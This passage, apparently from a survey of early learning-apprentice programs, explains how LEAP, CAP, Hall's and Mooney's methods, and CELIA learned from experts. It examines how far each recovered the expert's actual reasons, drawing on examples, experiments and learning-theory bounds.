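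Function is (w ∨ x) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ technology is nMOS → prefer three NOR gates

The logical proof gives the general form of the function, and the determination lets the program ignore the designer's name, the project, the time of day and everything else in the record.

The derivation depends on two assumptions that one example cannot test. The first is that function and technology determine which circuit is cheapest. If the answer also depends on how many other gates the output has to drive, the program will recommend NOR gates where they are a poor choice. The second is that the designer was trying to reduce cost. If the designer sensibly chose the NOR gates for their speed instead, the record would be the same, and the program would learn a false statement about cost.

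Mahadevan and colleagues evaluated LEAP by comparing the rules it learned with a set written by hand. This test suits an apprentice meant to save people from writing rules, because the hand-written set shows what the usual method would have produced. It is less useful for checking whether LEAP had learned the designer's reasons, since both sets could contain a preference for NOR gates in nMOS even if the rule-writer was thinking about area and the designer about speed.

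### Where the factors come from

Whoever writes a determination decides in advance what can count as a reason. If the theory of cost mentions only function and technology, every preference the program learns will refer to those two factors. If a designer avoids a certain gate because a supplier once delivered a bad batch, the program will still record the choice as a response to function and technology.

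The reason such a program attaches to an action is therefore a substitute for the designer's own, and it stays unchecked unless somebody asks the designer. It is better informed than most because an engineer chose the factors in the theory, but that engineer's priorities may differ from the designer's.

Davies and Russell point out that even when experts could provide a full set of rules, it may be easier to ask them, "What are the factors which go into making decisions about Q?" If the person answering is the one the apprentice watches, the factors are stated reasons. This question is also easier than Protos's questions, because the expert only has to list what matters, not explain how. But the answer describes a general policy, and experts can misreport their policies, as the British doctors did.

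A determination can be true without providing reasons. Davies and Russell's list includes both that disease determines symptoms and that symptoms determine disease, though less well. Only the first runs from cause to effect. Adding features to a true determination also never makes it false. If make, model and year determine a car's value, then so do make, model, year and the owner's shoe size, because any two cars that agree on the longer list also agree on the shorter one. A program with the longer list would draw no false conclusions, but it could not apply John's price to Bob's car unless the two men wore the same shoe size. A serial number belongs to only one car, so it trivially determines that car's value but can't help predict the value of any other.

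An apprentice can at least discover that a determination leaves something out when two cases agree on every listed factor but differ in outcome. If the designer uses NOR gates for a function in nMOS on Monday and the combined gate for the same function in nMOS on Thursday, then something other than function and technology affected the choice, or the designer made a mistake. An apprentice that kept its old cases could show the designer both circuits and ask what was different about Thursday. This question is more specific than a plain "why?", and the designer would have a good chance of answering it from memory.

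### How much a determination saves

Ruling out irrelevant features can greatly reduce the number of examples a program needs. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each case, and the program has to predict a yes-or-no outcome. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions, and a program that knows nothing else has to see them all to be sure of the rule. If a determination limits the relevant features to three, only the 2³ = 8 combinations of those features matter. The number of rules the program has to choose among falls from 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with more than 300 digits, to 2⁸ = 256.

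The saving is not always enough. If thirty features are relevant, a program would still face about a billion combinations. In 1988, Mahadevan and Tadepalli examined the problem in *On the Tractability of Learning from Incomplete Theories*, using Leslie Valiant's mathematical model of learning. In this model, a program learns successfully if it will probably find an approximately correct rule, and the aim is to work out how many examples and how much computation it needs. Mahadevan and Tadepalli analysed five types of determination, each consistent with a different family of possible rules. Only two of the five let a program learn the rule in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably as the problem gets larger. They also identified conditions under which learning remains feasible from determinations that have exceptions, such as the one about nationality.

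A later paper, *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, presents this analysis as one of the first attempts to measure the contribution of subject knowledge to learning. Researchers had already used the PAC model to measure the effect of restricting a rule's form, for example by allowing only a few conditions, whereas a determination restricts the rule's content.

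An apprentice given a list of factors may therefore still need more cases than an expert will ever produce. A designer may implement a particular function only a handful of times, while a person with a busy calendar arranges hundreds of meetings a year.

### CAP and the meeting calendar

CAP (Calendar APprentice) learned a user's scheduling preferences by finding patterns in the meetings already in the calendar. Mitchell, Lisa Dent and colleagues built it at Carnegie Mellon University. From June 1991 a secretary there used it to manage a faculty member's calendar, which made it the first learning apprentice in routine use.

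The laws of logic are the same for every circuit designer, so writing them down is worth the effort, but a theory of how one professor likes to spend the week would be of no use to anyone else. Mitchell (1991), in *Personal learning apprentices*, argued that personal assistants were impractical because such a knowledge base took too much effort to build and maintain, and that a program which collected its own knowledge during normal work might change this.

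CAP predicted the location, duration, day of the week and start time of each new meeting. It based these predictions on the type of meeting, facts about the attendees, such as their position and department, and earlier meetings. When the secretary entered a meeting, CAP suggested its predicted value for each item. The secretary could accept the suggestion or type something else, and CAP recorded the final entry as a new example either way.

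Every night, CAP learned again from recent meetings, using induction to build a decision tree for each of the four items. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, where each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. CAP then turned every path through each tree into a rule. One rule might be that a meeting with a single graduate student lasts an hour. CAP dropped conditions that did not improve a rule's accuracy, combined the new rules with older ones, and ranked them by how well they had performed. The next morning, it used the ranked rules to give advice.

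The case-based method that Wilkins compared with ODYSSEUS also learned from completed cases, and other apprentices used induction only for the features that a theory left unexplained. CAP used induction for everything and had no explanations, so it never had an explanation failure in the strict sense.

### How accurate the advice was

Mitchell's first experiments tested two of the four items, and on those two the rules CAP learned performed about as well as rules people had written by hand. This is encouraging for a program that works without supervision, although the hand-written rules were only somebody's attempt to describe the user's habits.

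Later figures come from 1,685 entries in Mitchell's calendar. CAP predicted the location correctly for 64% of them. It did about as well on duration, worse on the day, and much worse on the starting time. The day and time were probably harder to predict because they depend on when everybody else is free, and CAP did not have the attendees' calendars. A professor can decide alone to see students in the office for an hour.

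A success rate of 64% may be good enough for suggested entries in a form, because the secretary can correct a wrong one with a few seconds of typing, though it would be alarming in a program that diagnosed patients. A variant of an algorithm called Winnow, which takes a weighted vote among many simple predictors, later reached 75% on the same entries. The additional correct predictions, about 185 of them, did not require a better understanding of why Mitchell held meetings where he did.

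Accepted suggestions are also weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a professor doesn't mind whether a meeting lasts 30 minutes or an hour. CAP suggests an hour, the secretary accepts because that is easiest, and that night CAP counts the meeting as another example of an hour-long meeting. After some weeks, the data will show a strong preference for hour-long meetings that came from CAP's own suggestions. A cautious designer could occasionally leave the field blank to see what the secretary enters unprompted.

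It is also unclear whose choices CAP was learning. The calendar belonged to a professor, but a secretary used the program. Some entries followed the professor's instructions, while others presumably reflected the secretary's judgement about which room was free or how long such meetings usually ran. CAP recorded both in the same way.

### When the semester changed

CAP could not adapt as quickly as a user's habits could change. Mitchell, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 1994 that its predictions became less accurate around semester boundaries, when a professor's teaching and regular meetings change. Accuracy recovered as CAP collected examples of the new schedule.

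A simplified version of the learning method shows why recovery takes time. Suppose a program predicts whatever was most common in the last 120 meetings, and the calendar gains 10 meetings a week. When a new semester moves student meetings from mornings to afternoons, the old pattern remains in the majority for six weeks. If the program used only the last 40 meetings, it would adapt in two weeks, but it would have very few examples of monthly meetings, and one unusual week could overturn a sound rule. CAP's decision trees were more flexible than a majority vote, but they involved the same tradeoff between using many past meetings and using only recent ones.

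CAP had learned when meetings happened but not why, so it needed examples of the new semester's meetings before it could predict the change in their times. If student meetings were in the morning because the professor taught in the afternoon, a program that had recorded that reason could predict the change from the new teaching timetable alone, before the first meeting of the semester.

### Two reasons for the same room

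Even when a user's habits stay the same, past meetings may fit several reasons equally well. Take a professor with twenty recent meetings:

| Meetings | People attending | From outside the university? | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | One | No | Office |
| 8 | Three or more | Yes | Conference room |
| Next meeting | One | Yes | ? |

One possible reason for this pattern is that the office has only one spare chair. Another is that the office whiteboard is covered with unpublished work, which the professor does not want outsiders to see. Either reason would explain all twenty meetings. The next meeting is with a single visitor from a company, so it would be held in the office if the first reason is right and in the conference room if the second is.

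Programs that build decision trees typically choose the question that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. With 12 meetings in one room and 8 in the other, the uncertainty by the usual measure is about 0.97 bits, slightly less than for a coin toss. Asking how many people are coming reduces it to zero, and so does asking whether they are from outside. The program might therefore choose between the two questions arbitrarily, for example by taking whichever feature comes first in its list. It would then suggest a room based on a rule that had been right for all 20 meetings.

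Suppose CAP suggests the office, and the secretary changes this to the conference room. The correction eliminates the rule about numbers, and by the next morning CAP will have learned that outside visitors go to the conference room. This is closer to the professor's reason, but still not the same. When a researcher from another university who helped write the work on the whiteboard comes to discuss it, the professor will want to meet in the office, where the board is. CAP will suggest the conference room, because its features include where people come from but not what they are allowed to see. With only those features, it could not learn the right rule from any number of further meetings. The secretary could have supplied the rule in one sentence at the first correction, if CAP had asked.

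## Hall and Mooney: learning from the unexplained part

LEAP learned from a circuit once it had a complete proof that the circuit was correct, and CAP learned from meetings without explaining anything. Two other methods from the same period explained as much of an example as they could, set that part aside and learned from the rest. *Learning by Failing to Explain* (Hall, 1988) described a program that learned from precedents, which were finished designs paired with their specifications. *Induction Over the Unexplained* (Mooney, 1993) described one that learned from labelled examples. Neither program was a full apprentice, because neither assisted an expert at work. Their methods are relevant because an apprentice can often explain most of what an expert does and cannot explain only a small part.

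### A new gate in an old adder

Hall starts with a circuit that adds binary numbers. It differs from a familiar adder only in how one exclusive-or gate is built. An exclusive-or gate's output is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A program that needs a complete explanation learns nothing from this circuit, and one that stores the whole circuit as a new kind of adder learns something too specific to be very useful. The sensible conclusion is that the circuit is a familiar adder that contains a new way to build an exclusive-or gate.

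Hall's program stored its design knowledge as rules stating that a certain structure can sometimes implement a certain function. An explanation was a series of these rules leading from the specification to the finished circuit. LEAP's proofs used the laws of logic to show that a circuit worked, whereas these explanations showed how a designer could have arrived at it. This is closer to a designer's reasoning, although the actual designer may have reasoned differently.

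The first part of the method, *precedent analysis*, compares the specification with the circuit. The correspondence between their inputs and outputs is known, and the program matches inwards from both ends. Two internal points match if the same operation produces them from points that already match, or if they feed the same kind of component in the same position and the outputs of those components match. When matching stalls, the program applies its rules to the specification. It tries every combination up to a fixed number of steps, stopping when one lets the matching continue. Whatever is still unmatched at the end becomes a new rule.

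In one of Hall's examples, the two descriptions are:

Specification: y = delay(mux(K, 0, delay((a ⊕ b) ⊕ c)))

Circuit: y = delay(K ∧ (delay(a ⊕ b) ⊕ delay(c)))

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, and "delay" holds a signal back for one clock cycle. The multiplexer, "mux", passes on its second input when K is false and its third when K is true.

Matching alone accounts for a ⊕ b at one end and the outermost delay at the other. The program then applies four rules to the multiplexer, writing p for its third input:

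mux(K, 0, p) = (K ∧ p) ∨ (0 ∧ ¬K) = (K ∧ p) ∨ 0 = K ∧ p

The first rule expands the multiplexer, and the second replaces "0 and anything" with 0. The third turns "p or 0" into a buffer, a component that passes its input on unchanged, and the fourth replaces the buffer with a plain wire. Now the "and" gates match too, which leaves one difference:

delay(p ⊕ q) ⇔ delay(p) ⊕ delay(q)

The program has learned from a single design that it can delay two signals before combining them instead of delaying the result. It invents a name for the new function because it cannot determine what the designer would call it.

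### Where the boundary falls

The new rule is tidy because the program's starting rules happened to cover everything in the design except one thing. The first row of this table is Hall's case. The other rows show what the same procedure would produce from the same design if the program had started with different rules.

| Rules known beforehand | New rule |
|---|---|
| The four multiplexer rules | delay(p ⊕ q) ⇔ delay(p) ⊕ delay(q) |
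| The delay rule only | mux(K, 0, p) ⇔ K ∧ p |
| Neither | mux(K, 0, delay(p ⊕ q)) ⇔ K ∧ (delay(p) ⊕ delay(q)) |
| Both | None |

The designer did the same thing every time. In the third row, the program treats two unrelated ideas as a single technique. It can reuse that technique only where a multiplexer with a zero input sits on top of a delayed exclusive-or.

The boundary also depends on how far the program searches. In one experiment, Hall limited the search to two steps at a time, and the program conjectured a new rule that "not (neither p nor q)" means "p or q", although it already had the three rules needed to derive this. With a limit of three steps, it explained the whole design and learned no new rules.

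Another experiment used a circuit that adds one to a two-bit number and delivers the carry a clock cycle late. The unfamiliar part was a delay made from switches and inverters. At first the program's search was too slow to isolate it. Hall then gave the program four simpler designs that it could explain with its existing rules, and it stored the results as shortcuts. The shortcuts added nothing that those rules did not already imply, but they allowed the program to isolate the delay as the new part of the design and conjecture a rule for it alone.

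### Going back over old rules

A program that starts with few rules will store many clumsy combinations like the one in the third row. The second part of the method, *rule reanalysis*, breaks them up later. Whenever the program learns a rule, it treats its older rules as precedents and tries to explain parts of them.

Hall illustrates this with a schematic case. There are four techniques, each of which implements one function, f₁ to f₄, with one structure, g₁ to g₄. The program knows none of them and sees three designs:

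1. f₃(f₁(x), f₂(y)) becomes g₃(g₁(x), g₂(y)).
2. f₂(f₄(t)) becomes g₂(g₄(t)).
3. f₃(f₁(z), f₂(z)), where z is f₄(w), becomes g₃(g₁(z), g₂(z)), where z is g₄(w).

The program cannot break down the first two designs, so it stores each one whole. The first design then explains most of the third, leaving only f₄ ⇔ g₄ unexplained. Without reanalysis, the program stops there, having isolated one technique out of four. With reanalysis, it uses the f₄ rule to explain part of the second design, which leaves f₂ ⇔ g₂. It then uses the f₂ rule to explain part of the first design, which leaves f₃(f₁(z), w) ⇔ g₃(g₁(z), w). It has now isolated two techniques but still treats the other two as one.

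The result can depend on the order of the designs. Hall replaced the first design with one in which f₁(f₄(x)) becomes g₁(g₄(x)). When the program received this design last, it learned a rule that joined the third technique to the first. When it received this design first and the second design last, it learned a rule that joined the third technique to the second. It could not derive either rule from the other, and in neither order did it isolate any of the four techniques. This happens because the program discards the explained part of a design, which it would need to move the boundary between the explained and unexplained parts. Hall writes that prior knowledge had "effectively prejudiced" the program against one of the rules.

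### What one design leaves open

Hall ran about twenty tests of precedent analysis and fewer of reanalysis. In one test, the program started with no rules and learned from three designs how to build three basic logic gates out of transistors. A related program learned about simplified gears. None of the tests used designs collected from a working expert, so they could not show whether the program recovered a designer's reasons.

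The program could not always verify that applying a rule preserved a circuit's function, so it asked a person when necessary. The answer established only that the change preserved the function. Hall gives an example of a rule that passes this test even though, in his words, "a designer would not really use" it. Two circuits both end in a gate that computes "a and not b". In one, b is the constant 0, and in the other it is the signal y. The program matches 0 with y because they occupy the same position, and concludes that one may sometimes replace the other if a certain change is made elsewhere at the same time.

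Even a sensible remainder may include incidental details along with what the designer intended. Suppose the designer of the adder chose the unfamiliar gate for its speed and built it with a spare inverter from an earlier version. If the program can explain neither the gate nor the inverter, both go into the new rule, and nothing in this one circuit shows that only the gate was deliberate.

The program can also miss the designer's reason for a part it explains. A designer may put two inverters in a row to strengthen a weak signal. The program's rules treat two inverters as a buffer and a buffer as a plain wire, so it would explain the pair in two steps and set it aside, even though strengthening the signal may have been the purpose of the design. Like LEAP's proofs, the explanation does not show why the designer chose the pair over a wire.

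A cooperative teacher can reduce the first problem. Hall compares his method with SIERRA, Kurt VanLehn's program that learned subtraction from worked examples. SIERRA assumed that each lesson introduced only one new procedure and that the teacher wrote out every intermediate step. Under those assumptions, the unexplained part of a lesson is what the teacher meant to teach. An apprentice cannot rely on this, because an expert doing ordinary work has no reason to use only one new technique at a time.

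### Adding conditions to a theory that accepts too much

Mooney's method used several examples, so it could look for what their unexplained parts had in common. Mooney designed it for concepts that are partly functional and partly a matter of convention, such as a wedding, which includes some actions that serve a goal and others that are ritual. A theory of the functional part alone is *overly general*, meaning that it covers every true case of the concept but also some things that are not cases of it.

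In Mooney's small example, the program has to learn what a cup is. Its theory defines a drinking vessel as stable, open at the top and easy to lift, so it also accepts mugs and shot glasses. The program works in five steps.

1. It lists every feature that the theory could use in an explanation, such as a flat bottom, a handle or low weight.
2. It tries to prove that each negative example is a drinking vessel, and discards those that fail. A can with no handle and no insulation goes at this point, since the theory already rejects it.
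3. It deletes the listed features from the remaining examples.
4. It runs ordinary induction on the features that are left.
5. It joins the two parts, so that a cup must satisfy both the theory and the condition found by induction.

After the third step, the examples look like this:

| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Shot glass | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | White | Red | White | Copper |
| Volume | Small | Small | Tiny | Large |
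| Shape | Cylinder | Cylinder | Cylinder | Cylinder |

Volume separates the cups from the rest, so the program uses induction to define a cup as a drinking vessel with a small volume. Mooney used ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for building decision trees, for the induction. When ID3 worked alone on the full descriptions, it produced a different definition, in which a cup is anything red, or anything white with a handle, because the can also has a small volume.

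The method assumes that the missing conditions involve no feature the theory already uses. Suppose the concept were "teacup", and every teacup needed a handle. The theory accepts a vessel without a handle if it is narrow and insulated, and the program has deleted handles from the examples, so the program could never learn to require one.

Mooney also tested the method on a larger set of artificial cups. With no examples, it was 25 percentage points more accurate than ID3, because the theory already rejected objects that were not drinking vessels. After 30 examples, the gap had narrowed to 5 points. In one run, the method had found exactly the right definition by then. ID3's rule in the same run was 92% accurate, but it left out the bottom, handle, weight and insulation, so it would poorly explain why an object counted as a cup.

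### The hearing cases again

For a more realistic test, Mooney used the 226 audiology cases from the work on Protos. No suitable expert theory was available, so he made one. He ran ID3 on all the cases, turned the resulting tree into 104 rules, then deleted a random 20% of the features from the rules for each diagnosis. The damaged theory diagnosed 39% of the cases correctly.

Mooney trained the program on up to 150 cases and tested it on 76 others, averaging the results over 30 random splits of the data. It was more accurate than ID3 at every training size. After 50 cases, it was about as accurate as induction alone after 150. On a similar set of 289 soybean-disease cases, where the damaged theory started at 50% accuracy, the method did as well with 100 examples as induction alone with 200.

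These figures overstate how well the method works, because Mooney had derived the theory from all the cases, including the test cases. He therefore repeated the experiment with theories derived from only 90% of the cases and tested the program on the rest. The method still had an advantage with small training sets, but by 110 hearing cases it was no longer significantly better than ID3. The new theories were too strict, wrongly rejecting 16% of the test cases on average, and the method could not correct this because it could only add conditions.

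Another experiment violated the assumption about separate features by deleting some conditions from individual rules while leaving the same features elsewhere in the theory. The advantage over ID3 gradually disappeared on the hearing cases, but accuracy hardly changed on the soybean cases, because many soybean features carry the same information and could substitute for one another. This redundancy helps a program predict a disease, but it also makes it easy to replace the expert's evidence with a feature that merely occurs alongside it.

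The original rules for otitis media, an inflammation of the middle ear, used a test of eardrum movement and a measurement of the acoustic reflex. Mooney's deletions removed both features. After 150 cases, the program had restored them but combined them differently. In the repaired rules, the reflex mattered for patients with a different type of eardrum result than in the original rules.

Neither version necessarily reflects how an audiologist would reason. All four original rules required the patient to be no older than 60, which may be a useful statistical clue but hardly explains why an ear is inflamed. ID3 had found that condition in the data, and the experiment measured how well the program recovered ID3's rules. The audiologist Craig Wier had given Protos explanations for many of these diagnoses, and comparing the program's rules with those would have better tested whether it had found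 an expert's reasons.

In *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement*, Mooney later wrote that the method handled only one type of overly general theory. Its successor, EITHER, could also delete conditions and add or remove whole rules. With 100 training examples, EITHER raised the accuracy of two expert-written theories, one on soybean diseases and one on DNA, by 30 percentage points. It looked for small changes that made a theory fit the examples, so its repairs were still unchecked substitutes unless an expert reviewed them.

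### Why fewer examples are enough

Mooney explained the method's head start with Valiant's model of learning, which Mahadevan and Tadepalli had applied to determinations. In this model, the number of examples a learner needs depends on how varied its possible rules are. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can divide into positive and negative in every possible way. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, any learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to:

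(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Setting features aside lowers d. The method also discards examples, but this doesn't undo the advantage, because discarding them has two effects that cancel out. If the theory accepts only half of all cases, induction receives half as many examples. But the rule it finds also applies to only half of future cases, so it can have twice the error rate without raising the overall error.

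For rules that simply list required features, d is proportional to the number of features. If u of n yes-or-no features remain after removing those the theory uses, the method needs about u/n as many examples as induction alone. In the cup example, the theory uses 8 of the 11 features, so the method would need about 3/11 as many examples, or 27%, if all the features were yes-or-no. The reduction is greater for rules that require at least one feature from each of several groups. With groups of up to k features, the ratio is (u/n)ᵏ, so when k is 5, a theory that uses only a tenth of the features cuts the number of examples to 59% of what induction alone needs.

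The proof assumes that the theory is right about its own part of the concept and that the two sets of features do not overlap.

### Accidents and constant companions

Using several examples helps to remove features that are present only by chance. Suppose a program keeps every unexplained feature that all its positive examples share. Suppose also that there are 20 irrelevant features, each present in half of all cases. After one example, the program keeps about 10 of them. After five, it keeps fewer than one on average (20/2⁵ ≈ 0.6). This works only if the irrelevant features vary from example to example.

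An experiment that helped inspire Mooney's method shows the same thing in people. In *Similarity-Based and Explanation-Based Learning of Explanatory and Nonexplanatory Information*, Ahn and Brewer had students read about a potlatch, a ceremony in which a chief on the northwest coast of North America gave away valuables to gain status, and then answer questions about what such a ceremony required. Some questions were about incidental details, such as whether guests had to enter by the north gate. After one description, two groups of 13 students each answered 29% of these questions correctly. Each group then read about a second ceremony, and the score rose to 81% in the group whose second ceremony had different details but was 27% in the group whose second ceremony had the same ones.

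Mooney took the experiment as evidence that people learn the explainable and conventional parts of a concept separately, but it supports this only in part. Students given background knowledge got much better at answering questions about the ceremony's purpose. But further examples did not improve their answers about rituals that were required without any stated reason, although Ahn and Brewer had predicted an improvement. The contrasting example instead taught them which details they could ignore.

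Examples alone cannot separate features that always occur together, but knowing the purpose may. Wisniewski (1989), in *Learning From Examples*, taught people two invented categories of product. In the thirty training examples, "sprayed on plants", "stored in a garage" and "manufactured in Florida" were equally reliable signs of the category called Mornek. One group also learned that a Mornek was for killing bugs and that the other product was for wallpapering. Both groups then rated new products, including some with a Mornek's storage place and origin but the other product's functional features. On a scale where 7 meant certainly a Mornek, the group that knew the purposes gave these mixed products an average of 4.00, and the group that did not gave them 5.02.

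Mooney simulated both groups. His method, with a simple theory of how to kill bugs, gave these products a rating of 3.79, while induction alone gave them 4.60. The simulation also reproduced the other main differences between the groups. But to get these ratings, he replaced ID3 with a simpler learner and counted functional features double. The result supports the general idea of giving extra weight to explained features more than it supports his particular procedure.

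Later experiments cast doubt on the procedure as a model of how people learn. In *On the Interaction of Theory and Data in Concept-Learning*, Wisniewski and Medin (1994) showed people groups of children's drawings with either neutral labels or meaningful ones, such as "done by creative children". People given meaningful labels looked for evidence of creativity in the drawings, but the drawings also changed what they counted as evidence. Wisniewski and Medin concluded that models which add prior knowledge as a separate module are inadequate. An apprentice that learns only from the unexplained remainder has the same difficulty when an expert's later step casts doubt on an explanation it has already accepted. For example, if the designer puts a third inverter pair on a weak signal, the first two pairs no longer look like plain wires, but the program has already set them aside.

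## CELIA: predicting the teacher and recalling similar cases

CELIA was a model of a student who learns to diagnose faulty cars by watching an instructor. It predicted each of the instructor's steps, and when a prediction failed, it tried to infer the instructor's goal. Unlike Hall's and Mooney's programs, which set aside whatever they could explain, CELIA kept the whole diagnosis and used it to predict and explain later ones.

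Michael Redmond built CELIA ("Cases and Explanations in Learning: an Integrated Approach") at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He based it on studies of students learning car repair at a trade school. CELIA's task was easier than following an expert at ordinary work, because its expert was an instructor who presented steps one at a time, explained some of them and could answer questions. CELIA received all this in a formal notation, not in English.

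### Predict, observe, explain

Redmond's *Combining Explanation Types for Learning by Understanding Instructional Examples* (1989) describes the cycle. The instructor states the problem, such as a car that stalls. CELIA predicts the instructor's next goal and the actions that will serve it, then observes what the instructor does. A correct prediction counts as a successful explanation. If the prediction is wrong, CELIA tries to explain the difference between what it predicted and what the instructor did, and learns from it if it can. The cycle repeats until the instructor has solved the problem.

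Most predictions came from past cases. Protos compared whole patients, but CELIA divided each diagnosis into pieces, one for each goal the mechanic had pursued. *Distributed Cases for Case-Based Reasoning* (Redmond, 1990) calls these pieces snippets and describes how they were linked so that the program could also follow a case from step to step. *What Should I Do Now?* (Redmond, 1990) explains that CELIA gave priority to the case it was already following. If the results had diverged from that case, it looked in other cases for a snippet with the same kind of goal and a similar situation. It could also reason from causes and effects, or from a component to its parts. The order was not absolute, because the program also favoured steps that followed from recent ones. Eleven steps into one diagnosis of a stalling car, CELIA generated 26 possible next steps. It chose one that a snippet had suggested,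 which was to interpret the test the mechanic had just done.

When a prediction failed, the program had four kinds of explanation available.

| What needed explaining | Where CELIA looked, in order |
|---|---|
| The goal of the instructor's step | The goal it had predicted, then the other diagnostic goals it knew, then a more general goal |
| The earlier step that this one followed from | The most recent step, then earlier ones |
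| The choice of one plausible fault over another | A past case in which the mechanic had made the instructor's choice |
| How the suspected fault could cause the symptom | Its own causal knowledge, then the instructor's partial explanation, then a plausible guess |

### From a temperature gauge to a new goal

One published run shows how CELIA inferred a goal that was new to it. Redmond removed CELIA's knowledge that mechanics test their hypotheses. Without that knowledge, the program resembled one of the trade school's novices, who thought of a reasonable fault and went straight to repairing it.

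The car in this run stalls, and the instructor has suggested that the idle speed is too low, meaning the engine turns too slowly when the driver isn't pressing the accelerator. CELIA predicts a repair and finds four relevant snippets, with similarity scores of 7.6, 5.6, 5.6 and 1.3. The best match is an earlier repair of a low idle speed, so CELIA predicts that the instructor will turn up the idle-speed screw.

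The instructor instead announces a test of whether the engine is cold when it stalls, drives the car until it stalls, and sees on the temperature gauge that the engine is cold.

CELIA compares these actions with the kinds of action that each goal allows or requires. They do not fit a repair or any other diagnostic goal in its memory, but they do fit testing a decision, a more general goal that is not specific to cars. The program infers that the instructor is probably pursuing a special form of this goal, creates a new diagnostic goal for it, and stores the episode as the new goal's first snippet. It can then predict that mechanics will test a suspected fault before repairing it.

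This is closer to the instructor's reason than LEAP's proof was to the designer's. A proof that low idle speed makes engines stall would justify the hypothesis without explaining why anyone drove the car. But the notation in CELIA's input labelled the first action as a test and named what was being tested, so the instructor had already stated much of the goal. Redmond acknowledges that the specific content of a goal came easily because of how he had represented the input, and that human students often have to infer it. A mechanic at work might drive off and glance at the gauge without saying what was being tested.

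### Finding the step behind a step

A mechanic's next step does not necessarily follow logically from the previous one. In another of Redmond's examples, a car runs rough. The instructor suspects the fuel system, then a leak in it, then clogged fuel lines, then a clogged fuel filter, before testing these possibilities in turn. When all the tests are negative, the instructor suspects the distributor, which sends current to the spark plugs.

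The leak is a more specific version of the fuel-system hypothesis. The clogged lines come right after the leak but are an alternative to it, and the distributor has nothing to do with fuel. CELIA inferred these relations from its knowledge of which parts belong to which systems and which faults cause which others. By default it attached a new step to the most recent one, but looked further back if the two were unrelated. It also had rules to prevent some mistakes, such as placing a new hypothesis directly under one the instructor had already tested.

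CELIA followed the links when it reused the case, so they affected its later predictions. If it lacked the knowledge to connect a step to its true predecessor, it might connect that step to a different one and remember a diagnosis with the right steps but misleading links between them.

### Explaining a preference by changing weights

Often several faults could cause the same symptom, and causal reasoning could not explain why the instructor considered one of them first. When this happened, CELIA changed how it compared cases so that next time it would recall a case that led to the instructor's choice.

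In Redmond's example, CELIA predicted a faulty choke thermostat, but the instructor suggested a low idle speed. CELIA then found a snippet in which the mechanic had suspected idle speed and compared it with the one behind its own prediction. The idle-speed snippet had scored 11.6 for similarity to the present situation, and the snippet behind the prediction had scored 14.28. Four of the fourteen recorded features matched the present situation better in the idle-speed snippet: what the mechanic had ruled in, what the mechanic had ruled out, the tests done and the repairs done. CELIA increased the weight of these four features, reduced the weight of six others, including the car's type and owner and how long the trouble had lasted, and left the remaining four unchanged.

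Redmond calls this an implicit explanation and defends it by arguing that mechanics' own preferences are mostly inductive, since they rarely have statistics on which part fails more often. This is a reasonable account of how people acquire such preferences, but the new weights contain no reason that anyone could check with the instructor. Suppose the instructor checked the idle speed first because it takes two minutes. None of the fourteen features records how long a check takes, so CELIA would still attribute the choice to past tests and repairs. The weights are an unchecked substitute for the instructor's reason, and an expert would find them hard to review even if asked.

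### The instructor's partial explanations

CELIA's method of causal explanation came from EDSEL1 and EDSEL2, two earlier programs described in Kolodner and Barsalou's *Problem Solving and Learning in a Natural Task Domain* (1988). Both programs reasoned backwards from the symptom and forwards from the fault the instructor had suggested. If the two chains of reasoning met, the explanation was complete.

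Suppose that an engine turns over but will not start, and the instructor suspects a cracked distributor cap. The student can reason backwards from the symptom to a spark plug that isn't firing, but does not know what a crack in the cap would do. The instructor explains that it lets moisture in. The full chain is then:

cracked cap → moisture inside → less current to the spark plug → no spark → no combustion → engine does not start

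A student who does not know that moisture reduces the current may guess it from general knowledge about water and electricity. The completed chain then contains both a stated reason, about the crack, and an unchecked guess.

EDSEL2 also guessed when it had much less information. In one run, the engine would not turn over, and the program reasoned back as far as a starter gear that was not turning. The instructor suggested corroded battery terminals, about which the program had no causal knowledge, and explained only that battery terminals are often corroded. This still did not connect the terminals to the gear, so EDSEL2 assumed that corroded terminals stop the starter gear from turning. It stored this assumption with a lower plausibility than what the instructor had told it.

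When the program went through the same lesson again, its earlier guess connected the two chains. It inferred that corroded terminals stop the engine from turning over, added this to its table of symptoms and faults, and no longer needed the instructor's explanation. The conclusion is true, since corrosion can keep current from reaching the starter, but repeating the lesson had made a guess part of a complete explanation without any new evidence.

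The instructor had also given a different kind of reason for checking for corroded terminals, that they are common, and the program used this remark as grounds for inventing a causal link. Kolodner and Barsalou acknowledged that instructors sometimes suggest a fault because it occurs frequently, and that a program would need an explicit representation of such strategies to learn them. They also thought EDSEL2 should restrict its guesses, as EDSEL1 already did by requiring some general knowledge that made a link plausible. EDSEL1 could guess that a cracked wire reduces the current, for example, because wires conduct electricity and a conduit affects what it carries.

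### Twenty-four diagnoses

Redmond tested CELIA on 24 examples of expert diagnosis, presented in ten random orders, and measured how accurately the program predicted the expert's actions. The examples involved eight faults, mostly in the fuel system. The results come from his dissertation, *Learning by observing and understanding expert problem solving* (1992). In *Educational Implications of CELIA* (1994), he reports that accuracy improved dramatically after only a few examples, and he attributes the improvement to new cases and better recall of them.

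This is a better measure of learning from an expert than the share of cars correctly diagnosed, because it takes account of the steps leading to a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. But with three examples per fault on average, many of the later diagnoses concerned faults CELIA had already seen, so a program that stored and replayed the instructor's steps would also have improved. The experiment tested CELIA as a whole, so it does not show how much each kind of explanation contributed to the improvement. That would take further runs with each kind switched off, including one in which the program stored cases without inferring any goals.

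Redmond argued that cases matter most early in an apprenticeship, because one case shows a whole way of solving a problem, while a single new fact about a carburettor is seldom useful. If he was right, the early rise in CELIA's accuracy reflects its memory more than its understanding of the instructor's reasons.

Redmond also recommended that human teachers present examples slowly and ask students to predict each step. Some evidence was less favourable to immediate correction. In experiments by Albert Corbett and John Anderson with a program that taught the programming language Lisp, students who received immediate feedback did no better on a later test than those who did not. Redmond replied that the result might not apply to car repair, where students also have to learn how to reach the diagnosis.

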